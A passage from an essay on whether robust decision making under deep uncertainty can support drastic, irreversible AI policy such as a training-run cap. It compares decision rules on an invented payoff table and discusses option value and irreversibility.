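# Whether robustness analysis can recommend decisive, irreversible action on AI

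## The charge that robust planning cannot support decisive action

Robustness analysis is a way of comparing plans when nobody knows which future is coming. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for a robust strategy, meaning one that performs acceptably compared with the alternatives across a wide range of those futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. Planners have used the approach mainly for water supply, flood defence, energy and climate policy, and people who work on the risks of advanced AI have begun to recommend it too.

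One doubt about robust planning is whether it can recommend the more drastic AI policies under discussion, such as a binding international agreement to halt or cap the development of the most capable systems, or strict compute controls, which limit or monitor the chips and computation used to train and run AI models. If a robust plan has to hold up in nearly every future, including those in which AI turns out to be fairly safe, the analysis may only ever be able to recommend small, reversible steps.

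### How the method works

Robustness analysis is meant for deep uncertainty. Lempert developed the best-known version of the method with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. He uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the possible futures are or how actions lead to outcomes. AI policy has both problems. People disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive and about whether a strict national safety rule would prevent accidents or merely push the work abroad. In this literature, a scenario is one internally consistent possible future that analysts use to test strategies, without claiming that it is the likely one.

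The approach grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of combat. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and the two-month voyage left ample time for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. The later answer was that a model too crude to predict the future can still be used to test how a plan would fare in many possible futures.

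Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method, turns that answer into an iterative procedure. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* lists the steps in order: suggest candidate strategies, identify the clusters of futures in which they are vulnerable, then weigh the tradeoffs of hedging against those vulnerabilities.

Analysts and decision-makers develop the candidates through discussion. They list the goals, the available actions, the uncertainties, and the relationships among these, usually in the form of a computer model. For example, a government considering a licence requirement for very large AI training runs would enter the licence as one candidate, and could add a voluntary code and a complete ban.

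The computer then runs every candidate through many simulated futures. An early RAND study of climate policy, for example, compared four combinations of carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 futures, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. All of those futures reproduced the observed history from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

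Statistical algorithms then search the database of runs for a short description of the conditions that separate the futures where a strategy misses its goals from those where it meets them. The search might show that the imaginary licence fails when developers learn to train dangerous models with far less computation and a major country also stays outside the scheme. This is more useful than an average score because the government learns what to guard against.

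Finally, the analysts revise the strategy and run it through the loop again. A revision often adds signposts, which are developments to watch for, and actions to take if they appear, such as lowering the licence threshold once training costs fall by an agreed amount. People still have to choose a decision rule to select a strategy. One such rule limits regret, which is the gap in a given scenario between the result of the chosen option and that of the best available one. But the loop does not exclude drastic options, since the complete ban goes through the same tests as the voluntary code.

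### Why AI strategists turned to scenarios

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, took up scenario planning because it judged that forecasting had failed in this field. It cites a large survey in which Grace and colleagues warned that AI experts gave widely differing answers, which also changed with the wording of the question. Trained forecasters did little better. By one analysis, predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different questions, found better results but also concluded that AI questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute later had experts and proven forecasters debate existential risks for months, and the two groups still did not converge on AI.

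The tournament is old by the standards of the field, and forecasting may have improved since. The failure to converge is the more important result, because deep uncertainty requires only that the parties cannot agree on whose forecast to use, even if some of them forecast well.

Convergence Analysis builds scenarios out of what it calls strategic parameters, features of the world that determine which policies would work. Three possible dates for human-level AI, crossed with three levels of difficulty in making AI systems safe, give nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through. The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable, however. Hua and Belfield, studying the enforcement of European competition law under different courses of AI development, chose parameters that combine into 486 scenarios, and so examined each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues listed fourteen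 parameters with more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts to narrow these to four scenarios, which brings back the dependence on forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to reduce. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead recommends generating thousands of scenarios by computer and using tools such as RDM to design policies that do well almost regardless of which one occurs.

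A strategy also needs a goal. Convergence Analysis proposes "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity might avert an existential catastrophe, and suggests that they be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. Sustainability is demanding because even a constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, so a low risk must also keep falling.

In later work the group added that a theory of victory should meet its standards in all plausible scenarios, possibly by prescribing different strategies for different ones. Its three examples are an indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, a single well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce safety, and sustained efforts to keep defensive technology ahead of offensive technology. The moratorium and the enforcer would be among the most drastic steps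 governments have ever taken. Yet where no theory of victory is clearly preferable, the group leans towards measures that serve several of them at once, such as raising public awareness and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. It would go "all in" on one theory, or a few compatible ones, only if such measures were scarce. The charge against robust planning starts from the tension between the end state the group seeks, which modest measures could hardly produce, and the modest measures it favours for now.

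### What "decisive" means

People who call for decisive action on AI usually mean action that is costly, hard to undo, and binding on others. But an action can have one of these properties without the others.

A government that paid for military-grade security at every large AI data centre on its territory would spend a great deal of money, but it could stop paying the following year, and other governments would remain free to do as they liked.

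Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the learned numbers that make it work), by contrast, may cost the developer very little and obliges nobody to do anything, but nobody can call the copies back. That makes it an irreversible move that is not a restriction. A move is irreversible if people cannot undo it later, or can undo it only with losses comparable to what is at stake.

A treaty that caps the size of training runs binds its members. How much they give up depends on where the cap is set, and they would give up almost nothing at first if it were far above any run a developer planned. The exit clause determines whether they can undo the treaty.

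An indefinite worldwide moratorium would be very harmful in some futures and would bind nearly everyone. It is less clear how reversible it would be. Governments could in principle lift the ban, but the institutions that enforced it might be hard to dismantle, and nobody could recover the years spent without the technology's benefits.

The distinction matters because people tend to take an objection to one property of drastic action and apply it to the others. An aversion to bad outcomes is a reason to avoid moves with large downsides, and a preference for flexibility is a reason to avoid moves that are hard to undo. Neither is, on its face, an argument against binding other people. A plan may even become more robust if it binds a rival, because it then no longer depends on the rival's restraint.

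### The charge

No critic appears to have made the whole charge in print. This section reconstructs it from remarks by people who mostly favour these methods and from complaints about their use in other fields. Philosophers have raised different objections. *Tough enough*, a philosophical assessment of the norm behind RDM, examines among other things whether the norm owes its appeal to an unstated reliance on probabilities, which would be a serious problem for the theory. The charge discussed here consists of three claims.

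The first argument for this charge is that robust choice rejects any option that turns out badly in some scenario. A halt to frontier AI development, for example, would be a terrible mistake in a future where the systems would have been safe and would have cured diseases. An honest analyst has to include such a future among the tests, so the halt fails. The more conscientious the analyst is about imagining different futures, the more certain it becomes that every drastic option will turn out badly in at least one of them. On this argument, more thorough analysis would lead to more timid recommendations.

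Some advocates describe the standard in terms that invite this reading. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post that recommends deep-uncertainty methods to people concerned with the long-term future, describes scenario planning as developing plans that are robust to all options. Convergence's demand that a theory of victory work in all plausible scenarios is just as strict. RAND's usual definition is looser. It requires good performance compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, and a strategy can meet that standard despite a bad result in one of them. A rule that excluded every option with a bad scenario would also exclude carrying on without restrictions, which turns out very badly in futures where AI escapes human control, so the rule might leave nothing to choose. Whether robust planning can support decisive action therefore depends on the decision rule.

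The second claim is that robust planning favours flexibility over commitment. The textual evidence for this claim is better. Smithson and Ben-Haim's *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?* (2015) says that reversible choices are more robust than locked-in ones. One older definition of robustness is keeping options open, and adaptive strategies are among the basic elements of RDM. Marchau, Walker and colleagues' *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), the field's main handbook, sums up the common advice as committing to short-term actions while keeping long-term options open. On AI, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and should maximise decision-makers' long-term options. It expressly distinguishes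 this from restricting the pace of progress.

Waiting can close options as well as preserve them, so a treaty designed to be hard to leave is not necessarily a mistake, even if robustness means keeping options open. Smithson and Ben-Haim's comparison is persuasive when a planner chooses between a reversible and an irreversible way of getting much the same result. It gives less guidance when the reversible choice allows somebody else to do something permanent in the meantime. Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, may then support either choice.

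The third claim is that, whatever the theory permits, robust planning in practice yields lists of capacity-building measures, such as more monitoring, more research and better-prepared institutions. The nearest published version of this claim comes from climate policy. In the same handbook, Bloemen and co-authors report on the Dutch Delta Programme, a long-term national plan for flood safety and fresh water. They write that their planning method is in theory neutral about the type and order of measures. In practice, the preferred plan often starts with incremental measures, moves to firmer ones in the middle term and leaves system-changing interventions, or only the options for them, to the distant future. They find this understandable, because the largest climatic challenges are furthest off. But they also point out that money spent on improving the present system raises the threshold for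 replacing it, and that it is tempting to postpone demanding decisions in calm times. On this account, a series of modest steps can make the large step harder to take.

Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, report a related warning from Wise and colleagues, who saw too much attention to incremental actions and too few transformative ones. Wise and colleagues partly attribute this to how planners frame the problem. Planners who use decision-oriented methods assume that the government is able and willing to act on clear goals, so they overlook the interests and institutions that hinder larger change.

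*Decision making for transformative change* (2023) reviews 44 case studies that applied deep-uncertainty methods to infrastructure. Three quarters of them considered only changes to a system's parameters, which the review treats as shallower than changes to its feedbacks, its goals or the assumptions behind it. The studies that did include deeper interventions used models that could not represent the transformation those interventions might bring about.

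This is good evidence that analysts seldom consider drastic options, but weaker evidence that their methods cannot support such options. The review classifies the actions that analysts considered, so it does not show that drastic options were tested and rejected. Infrastructure agencies may also have few drastic options within their powers. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) names water resources, energy and coastal resilience as typical areas of use, and a water agency has no power to restructure the economy. Lempert, who wrote that paper, considers some kind of societal transformation inevitable and argues that these methods can help societies navigate it. That is a proponent's view of what the methods could do, and the 44 case studies are a fair reason to ask for examples.

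For AI policy, the problem raised by the practical claim is also the easiest of the three to fix. If drastic options are missing because nobody entered them, analysts can add a halt and strict compute controls to the list and run the tests. Adding them would achieve nothing if the decision rule were certain to reject such options, or if robustness meant keeping every choice open.

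## How the decision rule determines whether a drastic move can win

Analysts use many different decision rules to choose a "robust" option, and these rules can rank the same options differently. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven of them on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on the Rhine. It traces the disagreements to three choices analysts make when scoring an option: what to record for each scenario (the raw result, the regret, or a pass or fail), which scenarios to use, and how to combine the recorded values across scenarios.

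The choice of decision rule hardly matters if one option beats another in every scenario, but it does matter when the options do well in different futures. A cap on AI development, for example, looks best where AI is dangerous and worst where AI would have been safe.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can wait, it can build capacity by paying for inspectors, safety research and emergency plans, or it can cap the size of AI training runs now. It considers three possible futures: slow progress, fast progress with safe systems, and fast progress with dangerous systems.

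| Option | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Build capacity | 89 | 94 | 30 |
| Cap now | 80 | 60 | 70 |

*Illustrative payoffs on an arbitrary scale; higher is better.*

These numbers are illustrative, and a different set could make any of the three options win. They are useful for comparing decision rules on the same facts. Capacity lowers the score by one point where it proves unnecessary and preserves some value where AI is dangerous. The cap loses only 10 points when progress is slow, since few developers would have reached the limit anyway, but 35 when progress is fast and safe, because society misses much of the benefit AI could have provided.

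### Dominance

Write $w(a,s)$ for the payoff of option $a$ in scenario $s$. Option $a$ dominates option $b$ if

$$w(a,s) \ge w(b,s) \text{ in every scenario, and } w(a,s) > w(b,s) \text{ in at least one.}$$

Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers essentially agree that a decision-maker should discard dominated options, as long as finding them requires no resources. Researchers do not agree on how to choose among the remaining options. Dominitz and Manski write that there are at most reasonable ways to make that choice, and no single best one.

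No option in the table dominates another. Wait has the highest payoff in the two mild futures, and Cap now has the highest in the dangerous one. Build capacity is not dominated either, because it does better than Wait in the dangerous future and better than Cap now in the two mild ones.

This result depends on which scenarios are listed. Without the fast and dangerous column, Wait would dominate both other options, and no robustness rule could favor either of them. Dominitz and Manski warn in general terms that a set of possible states that is too small makes some actions look dominated when they are not, while one that is too large makes some dominated actions look undominated. A government that leaves the dangerous scenario out of its analysis therefore rules out a cap, whichever robustness rule it uses.

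### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule, under which a planner compares only the worst result of each option and takes the option whose worst result is highest:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{s}\ w(a,s).$$

The worst results are 5 for Wait, 30 for Build capacity and 60 for Cap now, so Cap now wins.

Economists have long considered maximin too pessimistic. Leonard Savage made this objection in a 1951 review of Wald's book, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that join the climate to the economy, calls maximin decisions often too conservative. But "conservative" refers to caution about outcomes, not to the size of the policy. In the table, the most cautious rule selects the most drastic option, the opposite of what the charge against robust planning implies.

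A more practical weakness of maximin is that a single scenario can overturn the result. If the government added a future in which a treaty partner cheats, the worst payoff of Cap now might fall below that of Build capacity. If it added a hopeless future in which every option yields 0, all three options would tie. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) recommends worst-case analysis only where the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case. He thinks that a worst case drawn from everything the laws of science permit may make the analysis too conservative to be useful.

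Savage's own proposal was to compare mistakes instead of outcomes. In symbols, the regret of an option is

$$r(a,s) = \max_{b}\, w(b,s) - w(a,s),$$

and the minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s}\ r(a,s).$$

The best payoffs in the three columns are 90, 95 and 70. *Wait* therefore has regrets of 0, 0 and 65, *Build capacity* has 1, 1 and 40, and *Cap now* has 10, 35 and 0. Their largest regrets are 65, 40 and 35 respectively, so *Cap now* wins again because its largest regret is the smallest.

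This result shows that robust choice does not reject every option with a bad scenario. The calculation includes the future in which the cap is a serious mistake, with its full regret of 35 points. Cap now still wins because every other option has a larger regret in some other future. If the government rejected any option whose regret exceeded a set tolerance in any future, no option would pass at a tolerance of 10 or 20 points. As the tolerance rose, Cap now would be the first to pass.

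Cap now wins by a narrow margin. If its payoff in the fast and safe future were 54 instead of 60, its largest regret would be 41 and Build capacity would win. A critic who believes that a cap would forgo enormous benefits can therefore win the argument under this rule, but has to make the case for different payoffs.

Minimax regret also gives no option the advantage of being the default. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts it with the usual way of choosing medical treatments from trials, where doctors keep the existing treatment unless a statistical test favours the new one. By convention, the test limits the chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment to 5 per cent but allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it over. Manski finds no rationale for this asymmetry, and objects that the test ignores how much harm each error would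 do. A government that refuses to restrict AI until someone proves it dangerous follows a similar convention, whereas under minimax regret it would assess waiting in the same way as every other option.

Analysts can combine the minimax regret rule with probabilities where they have them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) draws 100 model structures from the published literature. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure, then selects the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures. It finds that making policy robust to model uncertainties leads to faster cuts in CO2 emissions.

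### Rules that count or average

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means looking for a result that is good enough. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) explains the robust version with a student choosing among colleges. The student can score each college on features such as its biology department and social life, but the scores are guesses, and so are the student's beliefs about what will matter in two years. A robust satisficer first decides what would count as a satisfactory college, then picks the one that would remain satisfactory under the widest range of errors and surprises, rather than the one with the highest total score.

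With a list of scenarios, the simplest version is to set a threshold $t$ and count the scenarios in which each option reaches it:

$$N_t(a) = \text{the number of scenarios in which } w(a,s) \ge t.$$

The "Cap now" option is the sole winner at any threshold above 30 and up to 60. At 50, for example, it passes in all three scenarios, while the other options pass in two. All three options tie between 60 and 70, and "Cap now" is always behind above 70. At 75, for example, it passes only under slow progress, while the others still pass in two scenarios.

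McPhail and colleagues describe a higher threshold as more averse to risk. That description is reasonable for a city that must not run out of water, but it can mislead here. At a threshold of 75, payoffs of 70 and 5 are both failures, so a disappointing future counts the same as a disastrous one, and the option with the best worst case drops to last place.

RAND's usual version of the rule counts scenarios with small regret rather than a high payoff. If "small" means at most 5 points, Wait and Build capacity each pass in two scenarios and Cap now passes in one. If it means at most 10 points, all three pass in two. Cap now wins outright only if the limit is at least 35 points and less than 40. The charge therefore has some force against this version. If planners want near-best results in most futures, and most of the futures on their list are mild, a cap will usually lose.

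Equal weighting, or the Laplace rule, treats the $n$ scenarios as equally likely and compares averages:

$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} w(a,s).$$

Build capacity averages 71, Cap now 70 and Wait about 63, so the cap loses by one point. The result depends on how finely the analyst divides the future into scenarios. If the government split the dangerous scenario into accidents and deliberate misuse, with the same payoffs in each, Cap now would still average 70 but Build capacity would fall to about 61. Splitting a scenario this way does not affect maximin or minimax regret.

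Martin Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, avoids settling on one set of probabilities. The planner considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the scenarios, gives all of these assignments equal weight, and selects the option that has the highest expected payoff under the largest share of them:

$$\max_{a}\ \text{share of all assignments } p \text{ under which } a \text{ maximises } \sum_{s} p(s)\,w(a,s).$$

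With three scenarios, the possible probability assignments form a triangle, and each option is best in one region of it. Wait is best only where the probability of the dangerous future is below about 4 per cent, a region covering 8 per cent of the triangle's area. Build capacity is best in 48 per cent of the area and Cap now in 44 per cent, so the cap narrowly loses. Later writers, including McPhail and colleagues, also use Starr's name for the rule that counts scenarios above a threshold. That rule can give the opposite answer, as it does here at a threshold of 50.

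| Rule | Wait | Build capacity | Cap now | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 5 | 30 | 60 | Cap now |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 65 | 40 | 35 | Cap now |
| Scenarios at 50 or more | 2 | 2 | 3 | Cap now |
| Scenarios at 75 or more | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wait and Build capacity tie |
| Equal weighting (average) | 63 | 71 | 70 | Build capacity |
| Domain criterion (share of assignments) | 8% | 48% | 44% | Build capacity |

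In Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the analyst starts with a best estimate, sets the result that the plan must achieve, and works out how wrong the estimate could be before the plan falls short. Suppose the government's best estimate is a 10 per cent chance of the dangerous future, with the other two equally likely, and it requires an expected payoff of at least 50. Waiting meets the requirement until the chance of danger reaches about 49 per cent, and building capacity until about 67 per cent. The cap meets it whatever the chance, so it is the most robust option. If the government requires 75 instead, the cap fails even if the estimate is right, and building capacity becomes the most robust option, meeting the requirement until the chance of danger reaches about 27 per cent. Ben-Haim considers such reversals a general property of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends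 on what the decision-maker needs.

McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison. They consider it unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it measures robustness only near an expected future. Moshe Sniedovich made a similar criticism, and Ben-Haim replied that a plan may tolerate very large errors, in which case confidence in it extends far from the starting estimate. This reply works for a plan like the cap in the first case, which tolerates any error in the probability of danger. It is less convincing for a plan that tolerates only modest errors, since under deep uncertainty nobody knows whether the estimate is close to the truth.

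### No-regret moves and robust but drastic ones

In the strict sense, a no-regret move has zero regret in every scenario, so no other option beats it in any of them. None of the three options in the table qualifies. When doing nothing is also an option, a move fails this test if it leaves us worse off in a future where it turns out to be unnecessary. Build capacity fails by one point in each of the mild futures. If leaving us worse off in a safe world were enough to disqualify Cap now, it would also disqualify inspectors and emergency plans.

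Strict no-regret moves are also of little interest to a robustness analyst. An option that is best in every scenario either dominates each rival or always ties with it, so nobody needs a special rule to choose it.

Policy writers usually use the term more loosely, and "low-regret" is a better name for what they mean. They compare a move with not making it, and call it low-regret if it is never much worse in any future. Build capacity does very well by this standard, since it scores at most one point lower than waiting in any future and 25 points higher in the dangerous one. But this comparison leaves out the cap. Build capacity has a regret of 40 in the dangerous future when compared with the best available option, so a low-regret move can still fall far short if nothing more is done.

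The "Cap now" option is robust but drastic. It loses 10 points in one future and 35 in another, but it wins under maximin, minimax regret and satisficing at 50. It does not win under the other rules in the table, so calling it robust means little without naming the rule.

People who disagree about almost everything can support a low-regret move, since each of them loses little if they are wrong. To support the cap, they must accept a decision rule, a list of scenarios and a rough estimate of what would be lost under the cap. The table leaves out any plan that builds capacity first and imposes a cap if warning signs appear, so the choice may be less stark in practice than it looks there.

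### Whether robustness brings probabilities back

In *Tough enough*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine robust satisficing when probabilities are unknown and ask why anyone should settle for good enough.

The philosopher John Broome advises climate policymakers to make the best guesses they can about probabilities and then maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that robustness is attractive because the policy that maximises expected value on one's best guess may be poor or even catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. In the invented table, a planner who puts the chance of danger at 3 per cent would wait. But if the right figure were 40 per cent, waiting would have an expected payoff of 57.5, against 70 for the cap.

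They extend the complaint to several rules that use a set of probability assignments. A planner who judges every option by its lowest expected value across the set considers only the most pessimistic assignment for each option and ignores the moderate ones. Much the same objection applies to maximin over scenarios, where Cap now wins because of one number in each row.

The natural remedy is to favour options that more of the committee supports. But if the committee has infinitely many members, "more" needs a measure of size. If that measure is itself a probability, then by an argument of Savage's, the planner can average the probability assignments to get one definite probability for each scenario. Starr's criterion, for example, weights all assignments equally, and their average gives each scenario a probability of one third. The planner is then back to weighting the scenarios equally, which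 is a strange result for a method meant for people who cannot agree on probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that a measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is the true one. James Joyce and others argue that incomplete evidence calls for incomplete opinions. On their view, the whole set represents the right state of mind, and no single member has the correct probabilities. The share of the set that supports an option therefore does not measure how likely the option is to be right.

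They are not sure the reply will persuade people. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for the more common practice of counting scenarios, because exactly one of the scenarios will come true. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues noted in 1972 that their robustness measure matches equal weighting if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. Recoding the table this way at a threshold of 50 gives Cap now an average of 1 and each other option two thirds, the same ranking as the count.

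How much this matters depends on the threshold. At 50, Cap now passes in every scenario, so it is good enough whatever the probabilities are. At 75, Build capacity passes wherever Cap now does and in one more scenario, so no probabilities could put Cap now ahead. At a threshold such as 65, the count relies on hidden weights. Cap now passes under slow progress and in the dangerous future, while Build capacity passes under slow progress and in the fast and safe future. The count ties them at two scenarios each, which treats the dangerous future and the fast and safe one as equally likely.

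Ben-Haim sees the link with probability as an advantage of robust satisficing. In many situations, though not all, the more robust option is also the more likely to meet the requirement, and the planner can identify it without knowing the probabilities. His simplest example is an option whose result is certain, and Cap now at a threshold of 50 is close to that.

Even where a rule uses no probabilities, one can work out which probabilities would justify its choice. Let $p$ be the probability of the dangerous future, and let the other two be equally likely. The expected payoffs are

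$$\text{Build capacity: } 91.5\,(1-p) + 30\,p, \qquad \text{Cap now: } 70\,(1-p) + 70\,p = 70.$$

Cap now overtakes Build capacity once $p$ exceeds about 35 per cent. Equal weighting puts $p$ at 33 per cent, just below that threshold, so the cap loses by only one point. The threshold also depends on which mild future is more plausible. It would be about 18 per cent if slow progress were the only alternative to danger, and about 46 per cent if fast and safe progress were the only alternative.

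A critic can fairly question the cap, because a planner who adopts it under minimax regret does what an expected-value maximiser would do only if danger were fairly likely. If the real chance is 10 per cent, the cap scores about 15 points lower on average than building capacity. The planner can answer that nobody has established the 10 per cent, and that building capacity alone does better on average only if the chance is below 35 per cent. The two sides may still disagree, but they can argue about whether the chance is above or below that threshold. RAND analysts used probabilities in a similar way in the early climate study with 1,611 futures, where they mapped the probabilities at which a carbon tax alone did better than a tax combined with technology subsidies.

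### Why settle for good enough

A planner could pursue robustness without satisficing by choosing the option that is best under the widest range of assumptions. Starr's criterion does this. RDM's developers cite it as an inspiration, but they usually contrast robustness with optimising. Mogensen and Thorstad find no logical connection between robustness and satisficing, so they look for a separate reason to satisfice.

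Simon's reason for satisficing does not fit robust decision making (RDM) well. His satisficer saves effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one, whereas RDM analysts compare a set of strategies side by side. Michael Slote's version lets a person accept a good outcome even when a better one is available without further sacrifice. Applied to policy, it might permit a dominated option. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, which leaves planners free to rule out dominated options afterwards.

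Their positive argument comes from voting theory. Starr's criterion works like a plurality election, in which each probability assignment counts as one vote for the option it ranks highest. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each assignment counts as a vote for every option that is acceptable under it. Plurality elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, in which case the tax wins with 40 per cent.

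The same thing could happen in the invented table. Build capacity leads under Starr's criterion with 48 per cent. Suppose an analyst lists it twice, once through a new agency and once through existing ministries, and each version is slightly better under half of the assignments that favour Build capacity. Each would receive about 24 per cent, and Cap now would win with 44 per cent. A drastic policy should not win because somebody described its rival in more detail. This problem is serious in policy analysis because almost any option can be divided into many versions.

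Approval voting avoids the problem as long as the standard of approval is fixed. If an option is approved under an assignment whenever its expected payoff is at least 50, Cap now is approved under all the assignments, Build capacity under 89 per cent and Wait under 74 per cent. Listing Build capacity twice changes none of these figures. If the standard is 75, Build capacity leads with 46 per cent, followed by Wait with 36 per cent and Cap now with about 13 per cent. Approval voting therefore does not inherently favour caution or boldness.

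The argument is awkward for RDM because RDM analysts usually define a satisfactory result by its regret, and regret depends on which options are compared. Adding an option that nobody would choose can therefore reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose someone adds a policy of subsidising faster development, with payoffs of 88, 105 and 0. Its largest regret is 70, so it cannot win. But it raises the best payoff in the fast and safe future from 95 to 105, which increases the largest regret of Cap now from 35 to 45. The largest regret of Build capacity stays at 40, so Build capacity becomes the winner.

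Leaving an option out can matter even more. Without Cap now in the table, the best payoff in the dangerous future would be 30, and the largest regret of Build capacity would be 1 instead of 40. Build capacity would look like an almost perfect no-regret move, but only because the option that does much better when AI is dangerous was missing. If analysts seldom test drastic options, as the 44 infrastructure case studies suggest, such omissions may explain some of the low regret they find for modest measures.

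RAND defends regret on the grounds that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the available alternatives. That is a real concern for a politician who will have to explain the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding results that depend on irrelevant options. They also argue that if a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, and it had already been unavoidable when people chose, every option would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. For risks of this kind they prefer a fixed standard that does not depend on what else was possible.

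They do not claim to have settled the matter. Other voting methods use no threshold, and one of them might be better than approval voting. The methods are also too recent to have a record of long-run success.

Someone also has to choose the fixed threshold. For a water utility the line is fairly clear, since supply must at least meet demand, and McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing rules for such constraints. AI policy has no comparably clear line. In the table, the choice depends mainly on whether it is acceptable that Cap now yields 60 points when progress is fast and safe, a future in which people have gone without medicines and wealth they could have had. Someone who wants above all to avoid disaster may accept that and set the threshold at 50, while a parent whose child has a disease that AI might have cured may not. Analysts can report that the cap wins outright for thresholds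 above 30 and up to 60, but where to set the threshold is a value judgment.

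## Irreversibility on both sides of the choice

The claim that robust planning favours flexibility over commitment has its best theoretical support in environmental economics. Two 1974 papers showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more willing to delay an irreversible step. This seems to be a reason to delay a treaty designed to be hard to leave, or a permanent cap on AI. But continued AI development may also have irreversible results, in which case the same reasoning supports restricting it.

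### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain quantity as certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, restated Henry's result as the claim that a rational person who expects more information before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The subjects in their experiment mostly behaved that way.

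*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the argument using a two-period model. A planner decides whether to develop a tract of wild land now or preserve it. The planner can still develop preserved land in the second period, but can never restore developed land. Let $d$ be 1 if the planner develops now and 0 if not. The first-period benefits $B_1(d)$ are known. The second-period benefits $B_2(d,\theta)$ also depend on $\theta$, which represents what the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will prove useful.

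If the planner preserves the land and learns nothing more, the second-period choice has to rest on averages. If the planner learns $\theta$ in time, the choice can follow the facts. The difference between the two is the option value, which economists often call quasi-option value to keep it apart from other uses of the term:

$$OV = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

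It is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, and preserved land either 10 or 0 with equal probability. A planner who learns nothing will develop in the second period and get 6. One who first learns what preserved land will be worth will get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. The option value is 2, so developing now is worthwhile only if it brings over 2 more in the first period than preserving does.

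Fisher and Hanemann's own example is a wild relative of maize from a remote mountain range in Mexico. It regrows every year, and breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop. They assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat brings such a benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it brings a future benefit, worth at most $7 billion. In the second period, development is worth $3.11 billion on average and preservation only $0.76 billion. The option value is still about $0.33 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop the land for any immediate gain. A planner who considered it would develop only for an immediate gain above the option value.

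The option value in this example is about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development. It raises the benefit needed to justify the irreversible step but doesn't rule the step out, so even a planner who cares about flexibility will sometimes take such a step.

In this example, the irreversible step is development. If "development" means publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, then "preservation" means holding them back, and option value favours the restriction.

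### When the restriction is the irreversible step

Economists who study investment use similar mathematics but give the opposite practical advice. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the premise that firms usually cannot recover the money they invest but can delay investing it. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances. Building now gains 10 on average. If the firm can learn the factory's value by waiting a year, it will build only in the good case, for an average gain of 30. It should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than 20, even though building now is profitable on average.

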